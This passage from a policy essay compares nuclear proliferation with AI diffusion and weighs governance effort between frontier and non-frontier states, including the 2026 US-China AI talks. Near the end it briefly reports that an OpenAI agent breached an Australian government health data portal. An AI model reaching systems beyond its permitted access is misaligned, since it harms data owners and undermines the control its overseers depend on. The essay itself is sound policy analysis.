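Bell and Miller also found that pairs with one nuclear-armed state have more low-level conflict, though not more wars. They attribute this to states expanding their interests after getting the bomb, rather than using it as a shield while attacking stronger neighbours. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (Suh, 2023) shows that the evidence for emboldenment depends heavily on which pairs of states the analysis includes and on the statistical model. Writing for the LSE in 2013, Bell and Miller had urged researchers to make such work easy to replicate, since policymakers often lack the training to check it.

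More recent work suggests that counting only direct clashes misses part of the effect. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, find that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to fight indirectly, as the superpowers did when they armed opposing sides in other countries' wars. SIPRI counted six armed conflicts between states in 2025. Only the one between India and Pakistan had nuclear-armed states on both sides, but at least three others had a nuclear-armed state on one side.

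The period before a state has a usable weapon may also be dangerous. *Conventional Wisdom?* (Sobek, Foster and Robison, 2012) finds that the path to acquiring nuclear weapons is often violent. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and it joined the United States in bombing Iran. In these cases Sagan's first requirement was not met even before the new state had a bomb. The conflict data don't settle whether Waltz or Sagan is right about what happens once a state has the bomb.

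### Forecasts by pair of adversaries

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median expert said 5 percent and the median superforecaster 1 percent. The experts disagreed widely, with half of them giving answers between 1 and 18.5 percent.

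The survey also asked which pair of adversaries would be the main cause if such a catastrophe happened. Open Nuclear Network's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a summary by one of the organisations that ran the survey, gives the average shares:

| Adversaries | Share of the risk |
|---|---|
| Russia and NATO | 26% |
| Korean Peninsula | 20% |
| India and Pakistan | 19% |
| Israel and Iran | 14% |
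| China and the United States | 13% |

The three regional conflicts make up 53 percent, compared with 39 percent for the two between major powers. The remaining 8 percent is for other causes. States with about 5 percent of the world's warheads are therefore involved in roughly half of the expected risk. The division is approximate, since a Korean war would probably involve the United States too, and Iran has no nuclear weapons.

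These shares count every catastrophe above 10 million deaths equally, and weighting them by the number of deaths changes the result. If Russia and NATO fought the largest war in Xia's study, and India and Pakistan fought one of the four regional wars, Russia and NATO would account for about 3 to 29 times as many expected famine deaths as India and Pakistan. Two large arsenals are still the greatest danger on this measure. But a war between Russia and NATO could stop well short of the 4,400 bombs on cities in Xia's largest war, which would narrow the difference.

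Williams and colleagues also asked how particular events would change the forecasts, and the answers imply that a crisis between major powers matters more than one new nuclear state. The median expert saw a 25 percent chance that Iran would acquire nuclear weapons by 2030, and thought this would raise the risk of catastrophe by half. The median expert also saw a 25 percent chance that China would invade Taiwan, and thought this would multiply the risk by about 2.3. If the starting risk is 5 percent, learning that Iran would not get the bomb should lower the forecast to about 4.2 percent, while learning that China would not invade should lower it to about 2.8 percent.

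This calculation is rough because it combines medians from different groups of respondents. According to the survey, an event may also change a forecast by revealing how bad relations are, without causing the extra risk. The experts answered before the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on any of these numbers. The survey had few participants from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. Experts who chose to answer detailed questions about Korea gave it a median share of 28 percent, while the others gave it 20 percent. Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a much wider spread on a narrower question. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the next month, and the highest estimate was four million times the lowest.

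Still, the experts don't think that the two largest arsenals account for nearly all the risk. The two measures they rated most highly cover all nine nuclear-armed states. One is a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis, and the other is a set of national reviews to find ways that a weapon could be used by mistake. The median expert thought the network would reduce the risk by 25 percent and the reviews by 20 percent. According to the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, the experts put less weight on ending an American president's sole authority to order a launch.

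### How far the comparison with AI holds

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) likens AI to nuclear technology because both have civilian and military uses and both could cause irreversible harm across the world. Makrehchi argues that they differ mainly in how fast they spread. Nuclear fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas AI models spread cheaply once their weights are public. The Soviet Union took four years to match the first American bomb, and after eighty years only nine states have nuclear weapons. The open model GLM-5.2, which any state can download, matched the hacking abilities of closed models released only months earlier.

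Toner's imaginary world of ever-cheaper bombs fits AI better than it fits real nuclear weapons. A bomb still needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either takes a reactor or an enrichment plant that inspectors can look for. Each additional bomb needs more of this material, whereas a state that has an AI model can copy it.

If Makrehchi and Toner are right, AI will probably have more latecomers than nuclear weapons did. Nuclear experts are roughly as worried about the four nuclear latecomers as they are about the major powers. This suggests that share of the world's chips may be a poor guide to the risk from states behind the AI frontier, though it doesn't show that a downloaded model is as dangerous as a warhead.

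Kissinger and Allison add that nuclear weapons are physical objects that governments can count, while AI is much harder to observe. SIPRI can estimate how many warheads North Korea has, but nobody outside the country could say how many copies of GLM-5.2 it runs. Kissinger and Allison also point out that governments led the development of nuclear technology, whereas private companies lead in AI. A government that wants to restrain its own country therefore has to control companies as well as its armed forces.

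The rivalry between the superpowers is the best support for the two-power view in the nuclear record. They built thousands of warheads and kept many ready to launch because each feared the other. Bostrom calls this kind of danger Type-2a and names AI as another possible source of it. By that comparison, competition between the United States and China could be the largest single source of danger from AI. But India and Pakistan show that much weaker states can also have a dangerous rivalry.

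Kristensen and Korda report that AI now contributes to many of the systems nuclear-armed states use to command their weapons. Analysts assume that it is mainly used for maintenance, training and routine monitoring, not decisions to launch, but the secrecy of all nine states makes this hard to confirm. A government that relied on a model to judge warnings of an attack would need it to catch false alarms like the one Petrov caught in 1983.

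## How to divide governance effort between frontier states and the rest

A government that wants to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe has a limited number of diplomats, inspectors and engineers, and it should assign each additional one wherever they would reduce the risk most. A state responsible for 80 percent of the risk shouldn't automatically get 80 percent of the staff, because the size of a risk doesn't determine how easily the government can reduce it.

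Suppose source A carries 8 points of risk and source B carries 2. A unit of effort, such as a year's work by a small team, removes either 1 percent of A's remaining risk or 5 percent of B's. The first unit would remove 0.08 points from A or 0.10 from B, so it should go to B, even though A is four times as large. Each unit used on B leaves less risk for the next one to remove. The fifth removes 0.081 points, still slightly more than it would remove from A, but the sixth would remove only 0.077, so it should go to A. After that, about five units should go to A for every one to B.

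The table shows how many of the original 10 points remain under different ways of spending the effort.

| Effort available | All on A | All on B | Divided 80:20, like the risk | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 9.24 | 9.20 | 9.19 | 9.15 (4 on A, 6 on B) |
| 100 units | 4.93 | 8.01 | 4.30 | 4.30 (80 on A, 20 on B) |

With 10 units, most of the effort should go to the smaller risk. With 100, the best division happens to match the sizes of the two risks. A government that has barely started should therefore look first for the reductions that take the least effort, and move on as those run out. The table also shows that dividing a small budget badly wastes little in this example, but spending a large one entirely on B wastes a great deal.

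Some measures reduce both the danger from the leading developers (A) and the danger from states that copy their models (B). Better security at the developers might remove 1 percent of A and 3 percent of B per unit, because followers would have fewer stolen models to copy. The first unit would remove 0.14 points, more than either of the original options. A ministry that counted this measure only as frontier policy would undervalue it.

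Nobody knows the real percentages, and results aren't always proportional to effort. Half the work needed for a treaty may achieve nothing. But a government can often judge which of two measures would do more, even if it can't quantify either.

### Best shots, sums and weakest links

The value of one country's effort also depends on what other countries do. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer described three ways in which separate efforts combine into shared protection. In the ordinary case, protection depends on the sum of everyone's contributions. When each resident of a low-lying island builds the sea wall along his own land, the water comes in over the lowest stretch, so everyone's safety depends on the weakest effort. When several batteries fire at a missile headed for a city, the city survives if the best shot hits.

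If three countries make efforts of 9, 5 and 1, the best shot is 9, the sum is 15 and the weakest link is 1. Another unit of effort from any country raises the sum, but it raises the best shot only if it comes from the strongest country, and the weakest link only if it comes from the weakest.

Scott Barrett, also an economist, applied this to international problems in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?* One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everyone. Slowing climate change depends on the total emissions of all countries. Eradicating smallpox required every country to stop the disease, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. Rich countries where smallpox no longer spread still had to guard against imported cases, so it was in their own interest to help pay for the campaign in poor countries. Money solves a weakest-link problem when the weakest country lacks the means to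 act, but it may not when that country is unwilling.

Measures against AI risk fall into all three groups:

| Measure | What decides success | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a software flaw and writing the fix | Best effort | One capable developer |
| Inventing a safer way to train models | Best effort | One capable laboratory that publishes it |
| Reducing accidents with downloaded models | Sum of efforts | Every state that runs them |
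| Watching for new diseases | Mostly the sum | Every health service |
| Keeping a dangerous model unpublished | Weakest link | Every developer able to build it |
| Refusing suspicious orders for DNA | Weakest link | Every country with a supplier |

Chip controls can depend on the weakest enforcement or on everyone's combined effort, according to how many chips the buyer wants. The 32 chips that run one copy of Kimi K3 could come through a single careless trader, so one gap could be enough to defeat the controls. A buyer who wants 100,000 chips needs many traders, and each one that inspectors close down reduces how many chips the buyer can get.

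Weakest-link problems also differ in how many actors must cooperate. Companies that make DNA are far more numerous, and spread across many more countries, than companies that could publish a model close to the frontier. There are perhaps a dozen of the latter, nearly all in the United States and China. Getting all of them to cooperate is hard but imaginable, but the number of companies able to build a model of any fixed ability rises each year as training gets cheaper.

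### Deterrence for superpowers, denial for the rest

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose one policy for the leading states and another for everyone they consider too dangerous to have advanced AI. They want the superpowers to deter each other from racing to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and to deny dangerous AI to "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

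Their form of deterrence is called mutual assured AI malfunction. Suppose an American project came close to giving the United States lasting dominance. China would be in danger whether the Americans controlled the resulting system or lost control of it, so it would sabotage the project first. It could begin by spying, then spoil a training run or make chips fail, then hack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the site. Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks are easy enough that each superpower will expect them and hold back. A buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build and would still be exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, inspections, and data centres far from cities.

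*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends denial over deterrence for rogue actors, on the grounds that such groups are too unpredictable to deter. Governments would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the recipient, owners would report resales, and inspectors would check that the chips were where they should be. A chip could also estimate which country it was in from signal delays, and switch itself off if it was not allowed there.

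Under the plan Hendrycks and colleagues propose, companies would protect their weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, but not against the best foreign spies. They think stopping those spies would take years and would drive away talent, since Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. They consider theft by a rival superpower worrying, but say publishing weights that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat. They suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

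This strategy gives the leading states most of the work, but for a different reason from the two-power argument. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leaders are in the best position to keep the means of causing a catastrophe from the remaining actors. They don't think those actors are harmless or that fear of retaliation will restrain them.

Russia doesn't fit well in either group. It is not an AI superpower, and with thousands of nuclear warheads it is not a small pariah state either. The United States can try to keep chips from Russia, but it can't threaten Russian data centres as it could threaten Iran's.

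Sabotage is a less reliable deterrent when it is secret, because companies may confuse it with accidental failures. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often fail on their own, which helps saboteurs avoid detection. But a company that blames a bug will try again, and one that wrongly suspects sabotage may persuade its government to retaliate. An open attack is a clearer warning but carries a greater risk of war. Sabotage is also of little use once a dangerous model is public, because nobody can find and destroy every copy.

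The case for denial relies heavily on the importance of compute. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation of more than 95 percent between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests, and infer that a shortage of chips will severely limit rogue actors. The correlation shows that larger training runs produce better models, but not that a given ability will keep needing the same number of chips, and the evidence on falling costs indicates that it won't. Toner objects that controls on a fixed capability would have to become more intrusive each year while achieving less. She thinks chips that report their location are unlikely to stop terrorists but might help Washington and Beijing verify an agreement about very large clusters.

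### Preparing before a capability spreads

Toner would rather use the adaptation buffer, the time before a dangerous capability spreads, to build defences. Governments could train the operators of power grids and water systems, use the best models to work on defensive software, and plan how to recover from a large cyberattack. To protect against pathogens, they could check DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring, and invest in drugs that work against many viruses. She offers these as examples because she is not an expert in either field.

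Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and Toner supports delays of months or a few years. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting a capability before it appears, so that preparation starts earlier. Toner thought the buffer for AI that can help novices make known pathogens had already begun when she wrote, because OpenAI had said its models were on the verge of providing such help.

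Forecasting dangerous capabilities may matter more than delaying the release of open models. Suppose hospitals need two years to replace their most vulnerable software, and open models are six months behind the frontier. To finish in time, the hospitals would have to start 18 months before the dangerous capability appeared at the frontier. If developers delayed the release of open models by another year, the hospitals would still need six months' warning.

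Toner admits that this strategy could fail. Several dangerous capabilities might appear at once, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She also has little confidence that adaptation would protect people from AI systems smarter than they are.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had earlier set out a more systematic version, which divides the path to harm into five steps: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Limits on models act on the first two steps. Adaptation means assuming the capability will spread and acting on the other three steps through avoidance, defence and remedy.

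Their example of terrorists attacking vital infrastructure shows the difference. Governments can help avoid the attack by agreeing to track and prosecute the attackers. Defence means finding and repairing software flaws so that the attack fails. If it succeeds, backup power in hospitals and practice at restarting the grid are remedies that limit deaths. A backup generator works whether the attacker is a terrorist group, Russia or a runaway AI agent.

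Bernardi and colleagues say they are not judging whether any measure is worth its cost, so their scheme helps a government list its options but not choose between them. It also depends on institutions that work quickly, yet they note that societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Remedies are no use after an irreversible catastrophe. The loss of control that Bernardi and colleagues discuss is a gradual transfer of decisions to AI, not a system that escapes and spreads.

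The countries that may most need adaptation are also the least able to afford it. A country with few hospitals can't easily give each of them spare equipment and a security team. An epidemic that starts there can reach everyone else, so richer states would have a selfish reason to contribute, as with smallpox.

### The case against extraordinary controls

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that governments should rely mainly on resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They generally oppose what they call extraordinary interventions. A measure is more extraordinary if it restricts activity before anyone has shown harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't reject all such measures, but want stronger reasons for each.

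Kapoor and Narayanan object to denying AI to dangerous actors mainly because the policy depends on a single barrier. A technical advance that makes training much cheaper could suddenly break that barrier, and the damage would be greater if governments had neglected other defenses. Keeping nuclear weapons from spreading has taken inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military force, although governments had a scarce material they could control. With AI, capable states can match the frontier within months. To maintain the barrier, governments would have to restrict open models, then perhaps paid access to closed ones, then research itself. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of the policy to say in advance where they would stop.

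The essay also draws on the history of computer security. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Automatic tools for finding software flaws have long been far faster than people, and anyone can download them, but defenders use them more effectively because they have better access to their own systems. Teenagers were still able to bring down leading websites in the early years of the internet.

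That history is a better guide to cyberattacks than to pathogens, because a software update can't protect people from disease. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that a biological attack takes materials, equipment and practical skill, all of which governments can control without restricting AI. Their argument is convincing for attacks by novices and small groups, but less so for attacks by a state with its own laboratories. Against such a state, resilience consists mainly of early detection, vaccines and the threat of retaliation.

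Resilience also has a political disadvantage, as the essay acknowledges. It needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the American federal government is not good at producing. A president acting alone can restrict a few companies, and voters may like to see those companies bear the burden. But if governments will be slow to build resilience, that is also a reason to delay the release of the most dangerous models. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricted access may help for a short time.

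The disagreement is therefore narrower than it looks. Toner, Bernardi and colleagues, and Kapoor and Narayanan all allow for some limits on access, and Hendrycks and colleagues don't say that denial makes defences unnecessary. They differ mainly over how long denial can last and how much freedom it is worth giving up to extend it.

### Limits at the frontier, defences everywhere

While only a few developers can build a dangerous model, influencing them is probably the easiest way to limit its spread. One decision not to publish the weights keeps them from every follower. After publication, other governments would have to persuade or restrain each follower separately. Good security has a similar effect, because a single theft can undo that decision.

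This makes the United States and China important even to someone who worries mostly about Russia, Iran or a group of terrorists. But it doesn't justify giving the two leaders all the effort, because their control over a capability ends when others can afford to train an equivalent model. For a mid-tier state, that may take only a few years. If defences aren't ready by then, the leaders' control will only have postponed the danger.

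Defences can't come only from the leaders either. An American company can write a software fix, but a hospital in Nairobi has to install it. One laboratory can design a vaccine, but every country needs people to give the injections. Whoever has the best models should do the best-effort work, and the rest has to happen in the places that need protection.

Frontier states may also do less than other countries would like, because they bear the losses from holding back while other countries share the benefits. For example, a Chinese company that keeps its model weights private gives up users and influence, and an American company that uses its chips to fix other people's software has fewer left for its customers. Other governments could change these incentives by paying for defensive work or making safety testing a condition of doing business with them.

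### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol, in particular to keep models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. This is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues want from the superpowers.

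During Xi's visit to the United States in September, the two governments announced an AI dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported in *Urgent* (2026) that the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng led a first round that month, and the two sides set the next for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

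In November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. He put more emphasis on preventing misunderstandings between the two powers than on keeping AI from others, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gilad Abiri writes in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on that would also affect states behind the frontier, because it would cover the release decisions that determine which models they can download.

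Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, notes that China's account mentions keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. In Shenzhen, Trump also repeated his opposition to any "globalist regulation" of AI.

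The incident channel is more concrete but unfinished. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other, and would probably need technical staff to run the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November neither side had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

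The attack on Hugging Face shows why company reporting has to come first. The US government could not have warned China's about an incident that OpenAI did not yet understand. A channel that relied on voluntary disclosure would also have missed the cases at Google and Meta, which the companies confirmed only after press reports.

A warning channel between two governments also leaves out other countries. VOA reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. Australia has no frontier developer and isn't part of the channel, but it would have benefited from a warning. Adding countries to a warning system is much easier than adding them to a treaty that requires unanimity, because an additional recipient can't block a warning.

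Chris McGuire, a former American National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the two governments' relationship allows. He still thinks talking could help both governments understand the risks. The dialogue requires few resources, so it may be worth a good deal of effort even if he is right about its limits. But cooperation would do most to slow diffusion if it covered the release of open weights, which neither government has publicly made a subject of the talks.

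### Testing institutes and the United Nations

Other governments have a larger part in testing. An international network of AI safety institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not among them. The members try to agree on how to test models and compare their results.

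A state can contribute a lot to this work without building frontier models. Britain has no leading AI company of its own, although the American-owned Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But its AISI has measured how far open models trail closed ones and helped test Kimi K3. The institute has hired capable staff and persuaded companies to give them access. That access was harder to get at first. Bernardi and colleagues mention that in 2024 companies had released frontier models without any public body testing them, partly because developers found it difficult to deal with institutes in several countries.

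Test results are close to a best-effort good, because one reliable finding that a model can help make a weapon is useful to every health ministry. Testing still depends on the developer's consent. An institute can warn a company or its government that a model is dangerous, but it usually can't stop the release.

The United Nations panel has a wider membership and even less power. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, with 40 experts who serve as individuals rather than for their governments. In February 2026, the United States voted against appointing its members. The panel reviews evidence about the opportunities and risks of AI, but it can't inspect a laboratory or require a company to answer its questions. It is useful to countries without their own testing institutes because its assessments don't come from the companies or the two leading governments. But an annual report is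 too slow to warn them about a model that may be public within six months.

### Where money and staff go now

No public accounts seem to show how much governments spend on AI risks at the frontier and how much on risks elsewhere. Many budgets would be hard to classify. For example, a hospital that replaces an old computer system may be preparing for AI attacks without saying so.

Available figures suggest that public spending on AI safety is small compared with spending on AI itself. AISI has had around £66 million a year, one of the larger budgets for such an institute. That is about 0.01 percent of what five American technology companies were expected to invest in 2026. AISI's staff work mostly on advanced models, but their findings help protect countries far from the frontier.

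The institutions that deal with weapons programmes also differ greatly in staffing. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has about 2,500 staff. The Biological Weapons Convention, which Russia, Iran and North Korea have all joined, has no inspectors, and its support office in Geneva has had only three or four people for most of its existence. If AI adds most to the biological programmes of states that already have good laboratories, adding ten people to work on that treaty might do more than adding ten to the nuclear agency. But a larger office still could not inspect a Russian institute without Russia's consent, so the gain might come mostly from helping willing countries secure their laboratories and detect outbreaks.

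Spending is better documented for climate policy than for AI. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27 percent of climate finance goes to adaptation, with the rest mainly going to reducing emissions. With a similar figure for AI, we could see whether governments were neglecting defence. The 27 percent isn't a target, because the right share depends on what the next million dollars would achieve in each place.

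### What non-frontier states can do themselves

Most states can start with measures that don't depend on Washington or Beijing. They can find out which hospitals, power companies and water systems run software that nobody updates, and pay to replace the worst of it. They can practise running these services by hand. They can require companies that make synthetic DNA to check customers and orders, and they can share information about outbreaks quickly. These steps would also help against ordinary criminals and natural diseases, so the money isn't wasted if fears about AI turn out to be exaggerated.

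States that use downloaded models can reduce the risk they create for others. A ministry can test a model before connecting it to anything important, limit what its AI agents can access, and keep records that investigators could search after an accident. It can also keep AI out of the decision to launch weapons. These steps require skilled staff but not a frontier developer, and small countries might do better to share a testing centre.

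Some states far from the frontier also have leverage over the leaders. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea control parts of the chip supply, while Malaysia and Singapore can make smuggling harder. The European Union can set conditions for access to a large market. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents, wherever the company is based. A developer could avoid these rules by staying out of Europe, but few would want to give up so many customers.

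Outsiders can do least about governments that are hostile or about to collapse. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States helped secure uranium and chemical weapons in Russia after the Soviet Union fell, because it feared where they might end up. Frontier states could similarly give other governments, including ones they dislike, free tools for monitoring AI agents. These tools might help a rival use its models more effectively, so they would have to improve safety more than capability. The American programme depended on a Russian government that wanted the help and let foreigners near its weapons. Iran or North Korea might accept software that it could inspect and run itself, but would be much less likely to admit foreign staff along with it.
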